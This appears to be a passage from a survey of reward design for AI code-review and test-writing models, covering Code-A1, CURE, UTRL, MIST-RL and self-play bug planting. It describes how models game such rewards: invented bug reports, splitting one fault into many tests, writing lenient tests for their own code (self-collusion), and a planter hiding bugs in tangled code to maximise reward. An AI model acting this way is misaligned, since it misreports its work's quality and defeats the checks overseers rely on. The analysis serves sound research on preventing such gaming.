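The length modifier is in effect a bonus per bug report. Suppose the reward model gives 3.0 to a critique with two comments and 2.0 to one with five. A bonus of 0.5 per comment raises the totals to 4.0 and 4.5, so the longer critique wins despite its lower score from the reward model. The researchers tried four settings, which produced averages of two, three, four and five comments. As the modifier rose, critiques covered more of the serious problems but also made more spurious claims, and the researchers didn't know which balance was best.

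CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs, produced far more nitpicks and invented bugs than human reviewers, but fewer than ChatGPT did without the special training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training a model to find bugs makes it invent them. When the researchers left out the search for longer critiques, CriticGPT became more precise but could miss more bugs than ChatGPT did. They used the bonus per comment only to choose among the trained model's answers, not to train it. Contractors who started from the model's comments and deleted the bad ones invented fewer problems than the model alone and caught about as many bugs.

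There is now evidence that training itself can make a model see bugs in sound code. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, trained models to repair programs and rewarded them only if the result passed its tests. They then asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. The share that each model left alone fell during training:

| Model size | Before training | Tests as the only reward | With credit for precise repairs |
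|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| 9B | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| 27B | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |

These models repaired code instead of writing tests, so the result is similar to a false bug report but not the same. It probably happened because every program in the training had a bug. A model was never penalized for assuming there was one, or for making an unnecessary change if the program still passed. A tester who has to find something every week is in a similar position.

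The last column shows the results of training with a better reward. For each fault, Zhan and colleagues put the model's repair into an otherwise correct program and ran the tests to see whether the repair had fixed it. They also measured what share of the lines the model edited were needed for the repairs. Models trained this way left many more correct programs alone and passed about as many tests as before, although this training didn't include any correct programs either. Stronger models still have the problem, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol left only 48.0% of the correct programs alone.

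False alarms in code review also have causes unrelated to rewards. *SWR-Bench* (2025) attributes most of them to missing context and ignorance of a project's conventions. Its results also suggest that combining separate reviews by the same model can find more bugs without asking for longer lists, because each review misses different bugs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an improvement of up to 43.67% from combining reviews, measured by F1, a score that accounts for both false alarms and missed bugs. It also reports the false-alarm rate beside every figure for bugs found, which would have been useful to managers who ranked testers by bug count.

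### Many tests for one fault

A reference solution can't stop a model from reporting the same fault repeatedly. If a sorting program mishandles negative numbers, 20 lists with different negative numbers make 20 valid tests, and a count of failures gives 20 points for one fault, while two tests that expose two different faults get only two points. This is defect splitting, which Osterman illustrated with two reports about one dialog box, and a model can do it with almost no effort.

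One defence is to pay once per answer. HarnessLLM lets the model include up to 20 tests, but the whole answer earns at most 1. The reference solution must also pass every test, so each extra test is a risk. Suppose each test independently has a 20% chance of exposing the bug, a 75% chance of being valid but revealing nothing, and a 5% chance of being invalid. The chance that n tests earn the full reward is:

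0.95ⁿ − 0.75ⁿ

This is 20% for one test, peaks at about 56% for seven, and falls to 36% for 20. The reward therefore discourages padding without a fixed penalty for length, but it doesn't reward the model for finding a second fault after the first. ATGen has the same limitation. When researchers used it to choose between programs, using more than ten tests per problem brought no improvement, which Li and colleagues attribute to a reward for finding a single revealing test.

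To pay for each distinct fault, researchers have to know which faults are distinct. With real bugs this requires a judgment about causes, and WebKit and Mozilla draw the line differently. Mutation testing avoids the problem by planting the faults. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. These copies are called mutants, and a test kills a mutant if the change makes the test fail. The mutation score of a set of tests is:

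mutation score = mutants killed by at least one test ÷ all mutants

Killing the same mutant twice doesn't raise the mutation score. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this to measure repetition in tests written by a model called CodeRM-8B. The model wrote 20 tests for each problem, and the first five typically accounted for more than 85% of the final score. About 60% of the later checks covered parts of the program where earlier tests had already killed every mutant. The researchers had asked for 20 tests, so these results don't show that a reward caused the repetition.

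Their own system writes one test at a time and scores each in one of three ways:

- An invalid test brings a penalty and ends the attempt.
- A valid test that kills no new mutant brings a smaller penalty, which grows as the attempt goes on.
- A test that kills new mutants earns credit for those mutants, plus something for the quality of its checks.

Suppose there are ten mutants. The first test kills six, the second kills the same six, and the third kills five, of which two are new. Counting every kill gives a total of 17. If only new kills earn credit, the first test earns six, the second earns zero and also receives a penalty, and the third earns two. On the HumanEval+ benchmark, the trained model killed 74.0% of mutants with an average of 6.1 tests, while CodeRM-8B killed 45.5% with 7.6.

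Zhu and colleagues also capped the quality part of the reward, because a model could otherwise raise it by adding more and more checks to a test. They gave mutants in complex code more weight, which resembles paying testers more for severe bugs. But the model can't relabel a mutant to inflate its severity, as a tester might with a bug.

Mutation scores have gaps that a model could exploit, though this is an inference. Mutants are small changes to existing code, so they are a poor imitation of omissions, such as a missing check for an empty list. A model could become very good at catching swapped signs and still miss such omissions. It could also kill mutants with tests that require the exact wording of every message, but these would fail as soon as a developer improved the wording. Some mutants behave exactly like the original code, so no valid test can kill them. Zhu and colleagues filter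 out many of these because otherwise even a perfect set of tests would score below 100%.

A model can also keep adding tests for tiny gains. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) criticises MIST-RL for this, because under MIST-RL another test can be worth writing as long as it kills one more mutant. The *Ockhamareto* model instead writes the whole set of tests at once. Eight sets are compared on each task, and a set gets a bonus for brevity only if no other set does at least as well on both mutation score and number of tests and better on one of them. Within a set, each mutant counts towards the first test that kills it. On a benchmark that allowed both systems up to five tests, this model killed 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.6 tests, while MIST-RL killed 31.3% with an average of 4.7.

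The main part of their reward weights the mutation score at 0.8 and the share of tests that pass on the reference solution at 0.2. A set of valid tests that kills half the mutants therefore scores 0.60, while a set in which half the tests are invalid but the rest kill 65% of the mutants scores 0.62. The model could gain by including some tests that raise false alarms, but the separate credit for each test discourages this by marking down tests that fail on the reference solution.

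The right number of tests varies by function. Huang and colleagues looked at 100 functions to find the point where further tests began to add little. The median was three tests, but the number ranged from one to fourteen and had no significant connection with the length of the function. A fixed limit of three would be simpler, but it would leave some functions badly tested and still allow padding in others.

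Any limit or bonus based on the number of tests also creates an incentive to pack several checks into one test. Chen Ping's colleagues similarly combined several defects into one report to lower the count. Nobody has shown that a test-writing model learned this from a reward for brevity, but it would make failures harder to trace. When a test with ten checks fails, a developer has to find out which one failed, and if the test stops at the first failure, the other nine may never run.

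## Training the code writer and the test writer together

A test-writing model needs faulty programs to train on, and a code-writing model needs tests for its code to pass. Some researchers train the two together, so that the tests get harder as the code improves. Self-play, in which one language model writes both the code and the tests, takes the fewest resources.

Self-play could bring back the conflict of interest behind the Defect Black Market. A model that is rewarded both when its code passes and when its tests catch bugs might get the most reward by writing tests that its own code will pass. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, call this self-collusion. They argue that self-play can prevent it only by hiding the code from the model while it writes tests, which makes the tests too general to catch a program's particular mistakes. They instead use two models with opposed rewards.

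### How Code-A1 works

Both models start as copies of the same one, a coding version of Qwen2.5. They train on 9,688 hard programming problems, each with a reference solution. A round has four steps:

1. The code writer produces eight programs for a problem.
2. The test writer reads each program and produces eight sets of tests for it.
3. The researchers run every test on the reference solution to see whether it is valid.
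4. They run each program on the new tests and on a store of tests that earlier programs failed, then update both models.

The Mistake Book stores tests that programs have failed. It keeps a count of failures for each test, lowers the count when a program passes, and drops the test when the count reaches zero. Its main purpose is to stop the code writer from reintroducing bugs it had learned to avoid.

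The rewards are:

Code writer = ½ × (H + N)

Test writer = w × V + (1 − w) × ½ × (H − N + 1)

- H is the share of stored tests that the program passes.
- N is the share of new tests that it passes. For the code writer, this is an average over the eight sets.
- V is the share of tests in the set that are valid.
- w is the weight on validity, which the researchers set to 0.5.

If the store holds nothing for a problem, the code writer earns N and the test writer earns w × V + (1 − w) × (1 − N).

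Only five tests in each set count. The prompt asks for eight and warns that only the first few will matter. With no fixed number, the test writer could settle on a single safe test or submit a huge batch and hope that some worked. An exact repeat of another test counts as invalid. If a test has a usable input but the wrong expected output, the researchers replace that output with the reference solution's and still run the test on the program. The mistake therefore lowers the test writer's validity score without penalising good code.

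### An illustration of the conflict

Suppose that a program passes 60% of the stored tests, and that the test writer can produce either hard tests, some of them invalid, or trivial ones. These numbers are invented, with w at 0.5:

| New tests | N | V | Test writer | Code writer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Trivial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.45 |

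A separate test writer earns more from the hard tests. A single model that collects both rewards earns more from the trivial ones.

The joint-payoff rule for testers and developers explains the difference. If there is only one set of five tests, each additional failing test gains the test writer 0.05 and loses the code writer 0.10. Their combined reward falls by 0.05, so a single model in both roles gains by hiding bugs. If w were zero, the gain and the loss would be equal, as they were when Raymond Chen paid testers himself, but the test writer would get no reward for getting the expected output right.

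The separate test writer's preference for hard tests could also easily disappear. If only 70% of the hard tests were valid, they would earn 0.65, the same as the trivial ones.

The illustration assumes that training rewards the model for the total. The four training systems described in this section instead reward programs and tests separately, even when one model writes both. Code-A1 then compares each answer with others of the same kind, so if all eight programs pass a trivial set of tests, they score the same and training doesn't favour any of them. Training of this kind encourages collusion much less than the totals suggest. The risk should be greatest if a model writes the program and its tests in one answer and receives a single score for both. This is an inference from how the training works, and none of these studies tested it.

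### Results by model size

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They compared Code-A1 with training on human-written tests, and with self-play in which the model wrote tests without seeing the code. The programming score is an average over three benchmarks. Test accuracy is the share of tests that were correct, and only valid tests count towards the mutation score.

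| Size | Method | Programming | Test accuracy | Mutation score | Accuracy × mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Human-written tests | 56.23 | – | – | – |
| 1.5B | Self-play, code hidden | 55.88 | 23.39 | 28.91 | 6.76 |
| 1.5B | Code-A1 | 56.95 | 27.05 | 26.41 | 7.14 |
| 3B | Human-written tests | 65.14 | – | – | – |
| 3B | Self-play, code hidden | 64.67 | 29.64 | 50.92 | 15.09 |
| 3B | Code-A1 | 66.15 | 30.86 | 49.56 | 15.29 |
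| 7B | Human-written tests | 70.37 | – | – | – |
| 7B | Self-play, code hidden | 70.39 | 35.13 | 55.57 | 19.52 |
| 7B | Code-A1 | 70.72 | 37.15 | 53.14 | 19.74 |

Code-A1 has the best programming score at every model size, but it leads self-play by only 1.1, 1.5 and 0.3 points. Gaps this small could be partly due to luck in a particular training run. Before training, the models scored 51.21, 60.84 and 68.35, so each of the three methods produced most of the improvement.

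The mutation scores fit poorly with the theory that hiding the code makes tests too general. If it did, self-play's tests should catch fewer faults than Code-A1's, but they caught more at all three sizes. Code-A1 scores higher on the combined measure only because more of its tests are correct.

One possible reason is that Code-A1 rewards defect splitting. The test writer gets more reward for each test that fails, even if five failures have the same cause. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a program must find every distinct set of three numbers that adds up to a target. The code writer's program passed all the human-written tests but listed some answers more than once when the input contained repeated numbers. After training, the test writer found this bug with the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1. But all eight tests in its answer use repeated numbers, and one is the same list doubled, −4, 2, 2,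 2, 2. The rule against duplicates doesn't exclude these tests because they aren't exact copies.

The scores for smaller samples fit this explanation at two of the three model sizes. Code-A1's 1.5B and 7B models had higher mutation scores than self-play with one sample but lower scores with two or five, as expected if their extra tests added little. The 3B model scored lower than self-play at all of these sample sizes.

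Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system from the smallest model:

| Version of the 1.5B model | Programming | Accuracy × mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Full Code-A1 | 56.95 | 7.14 |
| Test writer doesn't predict outputs | 56.59 | 2.43 |
| No store of past failures | 55.78 | 6.99 |
| Test writer can't see the code | 55.00 | 5.59 |

The store mostly helped the code writer, as intended. When the test writer didn't have to predict outputs, it got much worse at writing complete tests, but the code writer barely got worse.

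The last row matters most for the argument about collusion. With the code hidden, two models scored 55.00, while one model in both roles scored 55.88. In this experiment, separating the roles therefore brought no benefit on its own, and the improvement came from letting the test writer read the code.

### Has anyone measured the collusion?

Wang and colleagues assumed that a single model would collude if it could see its own code. They always hid the code from their self-play model, so their results can't show whether it would have colluded otherwise. They support the assumption by citing a 2024 study of reward tampering in language models, a related but different problem.

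Researchers could check for collusion directly by training the missing version, with one model in both roles and the code visible, and running its tests on faulty programs that played no part in the rewards. If the model's reward rose while its tests caught fewer of those faults, that would be good evidence of collusion. Comparing separate rewards with a combined one would show whether the scoring matters as much as inferred above.

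Code-A1 reports a measured case of trivial tests, but it involves two models. When the researchers set w to 1, rewarding the test writer only for valid tests, it settled on trivial ones and the code writer's reward was inflated. When they set w to 0, training was unstable and the combined measure of test quality fell from 7.14 to 3.94. Both failures resulted from what was rewarded and didn't require collusion.

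The closest measured failure of self-play involves roles other than code writer and test writer. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a proposer writes a Python function and an input, and a solver predicts what the function will print. When the researchers removed the gate on the training data, training collapsed irreversibly whatever reward they used. The same thing happened in a tiny artificial language with 15 operators, so quirks of Python weren't the cause. Training collapsed faster when the proposer had access to verified answers but the solver's reward wasn't checked against them. These results show that self-play can fail badly, but not that a model learned to test its own code leniently.

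A wrong program and a wrong test can also agree by accident. *CoSPlay* (2026) describes a system that writes programs and tests for a problem and uses each to improve the other, without further training. It replaces the tests that the fewest programs pass, to break up what the researchers call "spurious" coupling between code and tests. They recognise that a test every program fails may be wrong, or may be the only one that exposes a bug the programs all share. A reference solution would show which is true, but a system that solves new problems doesn't have one.

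### UTRL and CURE

*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes UTRL, a system that also trains two models against each other. The test writer receives only the problem description. UTRL uses a reference solution to determine which of its tests are valid, then rewards the test writer for the share of programs that fail at least one valid test. If three of its five tests are valid and four of six programs fail at least one of those three, this part of the reward is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67.

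A program counts as caught once, however many tests it fails, so repeating a test brings no extra credit for catching it. A second part of the reward deals with sets that contain only a few trivial tests:

validity reward = valid tests ÷ the larger of (tests written, a set minimum)

If the minimum were ten, a single trivial test would earn 0.1 instead of 1. The test writer could still reach the minimum with easy tests, but those tests wouldn't earn the reward for catching programs.

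Lee and colleagues took turns training the test writer and the code writer. At first, the test writer's reward for catching faulty programs levelled off at 0.626. After the code writer had trained against those tests, the reward fell to 0.375 because the new programs were harder to fault. Further training raised it to 0.447, but a third round brought no notable improvement. The final code writer solved 15.3% of a set of competition problems, almost as many as one trained on human-written tests (15.9%). A model trained on tests written by OpenAI's GPT-4o solved fewer than 12%.

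CURE, described in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), uses one model to write both code and tests, with no reference solution. It prevents collusion by scoring programs only on human-written tests, so the model can't earn reward for its code by making its own tests easier.

The human-written tests also decide which programs count as correct when CURE scores the model's tests. Suppose the model writes 16 programs, of which six pass every human-written test and ten don't. A new test would score as follows:

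- +7 if all six correct programs pass it and seven of the wrong ones fail
- 0 if every program passes it
- 0 if every program fails it
- −3 if a correct program fails it and three wrong ones pass.

A trivial test and an impossible one are therefore equally worthless. The researchers also tried a simpler reward of 1 for any test that all the correct programs passed. This gave the model little incentive to write demanding tests, and wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests, compared with 36.5% under the full formula.

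CURE's weakness is that a program can pass every human-written test and still be wrong, like the one in the Code-A1 example. CURE would have counted that program as correct and denied the reward to a test that exposed its repeated answers. The model would therefore get the least reward for finding bugs that the human testers had missed, which are the ones most worth finding. If none of the 16 programs is correct, CURE has nothing to check a new test against.

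Removing the reference solution therefore didn't make CURE independent of outside help. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, arguing that the label "code-free" hides something important when a system writes tests without seeing any code but used a reference program in training. The CURE researchers suggest self-supervision without any labelled data as a next step. If the model's own tests then decided its reward for code, collusion would again be possible.

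### Rewarding a model for planting bugs

Managers feared that bug bonuses would encourage people to plant bugs and then fix them. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained one 32-billion-parameter model to do both in real software projects. When planting a bug, the model breaks the code, then removes or weakens the tests that would have caught it. When repairing, it gets the damaged project and a description of the missing test changes, and has to make the original tests pass again.

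The researchers run the code to check whether a planted bug is acceptable. The chosen tests must pass on the original project, and enough of them must fail after the bug is planted. Weakening the tests must then hide some of those failures. The researchers also restore each altered file separately and require at least one failing test to pass each time. This prevents the planter from padding a bug with irrelevant changes. Before scoring a repair, they put back the original test files so the repairer can't succeed by editing the tests. They also erase the project's history, because it might contain the answer.

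If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the planter's reward is:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −0.8 if every repair succeeds or none does
- 1 − 1.8 × s otherwise.

The repairer earns 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the planter earns 0.775 and the repairer averages −0.75, for a total of 0.025. If seven succeed, the planter earns −0.575 and the repairer averages 0.75, for a total of 0.175. A model that added its rewards together would therefore have a slight incentive to plant easy bugs, much weaker than in the Code-A1 illustration.

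The model did almost as well when Wei and colleagues dropped the reward for difficulty and rewarded the planter only for passing the checks. They suspect the difficulty reward helped little because a single success rate gives the planter too little information about what made a bug hard. The instructions had a clearer effect. When the researchers just asked for bugs, the planter tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. It produced more useful bugs when they told it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes to the project.

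The trained model improved by 10.4 percentage points on one benchmark of real software problems and by 7.8 on another. It also beat a version trained on problems and tests prepared by people. Training the model only to plant bugs made it worse at fixing them.

Wei and colleagues also described how a more capable planter could defeat the system. With eight repair attempts, its expected reward is highest when each attempt has about a one-in-four chance of success. By planting a bug that appears at random in code too tangled to understand, the planter could set those odds and get the maximum expected reward while the repairer learned nothing. It could also keep making longer versions of one narrow kind of problem. The researchers present both strategies as theoretical and don't report seeing either. They recommend basing the bugs on varied real projects and keeping the planter close to its original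 instructions. They also acknowledge that a model trained to plant bugs and weaken tests could be misused.

The four systems have different safeguards:

| System | Who or what judges validity | Safeguard against trivial work | Safeguard against planting or hiding bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | Reference solution | Test writer earns more when programs fail | Code writer loses reward for each failure |
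| UTRL | Reference solution | Reward for catching programs, and a minimum number of tests | Code writer loses reward for each failure |
| CURE | Programs that pass all the human-written tests | No reward for a test that every program passes | The model's own tests don't affect its reward for code |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Original project and its tests | Penalty for bugs that every repair fixes, and instructions to make larger changes | Planting is the task; original tests return before scoring |

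In the first three, a bug never increases the code writer's reward, so the code writer has no reason to plant one. It could still gain by hiding a bug. In Code-A1 the test writer reads the program, so confusing code or a misleading comment might lead it to look in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues don't report this, but their reward wouldn't discourage it.

### Shared blind spots

Two models can miss the same bug even when neither is rewarded for hiding it. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) taught a small model that "at most 7" means "less than 7". The model then wrote tasks and programs to compute the answers, and trained on its own solutions that matched those answers.

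Running the programs didn't correct the mistake, because they contained it too. At the start of one run, all 431 answers that the researchers could check followed the wrong reading. After three rounds of training, the model answered test questions correctly at most 3% of the time in each of four runs. When the original model, without the planted mistake, wrote the programs for the answers, the rate rose to between 23% and 58%.

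Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the result is partly built in, since they had taught the model to write the mistake into its programs. They also knew that the second model didn't share the mistake, which nobody could know about a natural one. But the experiment shows why using two models isn't enough. Code-A1's models start from the same checkpoint, so they probably begin with many of the same misunderstandings. In ATGEN, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write the faulty code and a Qwen model to write the tests, which should reduce the overlap.

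A reference solution would correct a wrong answer to a question about "at most 7", but it wouldn't add questions that nobody wrote. Chauhan and colleagues asked the altered model to write cases in which the limit didn't appear in the list of numbers. It wrote none in the 2,061 tasks they could check, while the original model wrote such cases in 27% of its tasks. A test writer with a similar gap could write only valid tests and still never try the input that exposes a bug.

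Even the right answer may not help training if the model never produces it. The researchers also planted a mistake about counting positions in a list, which the model made almost every time. Training used only tasks that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others, so it included very few that could have corrected the mistake. In one run, the frequency of the mistake barely changed after six rounds. Code-A1 has a similar limit, because when eight programs all fail the same tests, training has no basis for preferring one over another.

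### Where the comparison with people fails

The testers and developers in the Defect Black Market had to find partners and trust each other. Training a code writer and a test writer together can produce lenient tests without any agreement between them, so there may be no message or plan for an investigator to find.

The usual deterrents don't apply to a model either, because it has no salary or reputation to lose. When researchers detect a bad answer, the only penalty is a lower score, and a trick that fails nine times in ten may still become more common during training if the tenth attempt scores well enough.

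Researchers have one advantage over employers because they can erase a model's training and start again with a different reward. When Hoffman's managers changed the rules, their staff still remembered how they had got round the old ones.

Collusion may also be harder between separate models than between people. In Code-A1, a test writer that deliberately wrote weak tests for a program would lose reward. The code writer couldn't make up that loss, because it can't transfer any of its own reward and each answer earns a score only for the current round. This protection comes from the scoring, so it could disappear if researchers gave both models a shared bonus for finishing a project, as firms often do with people.
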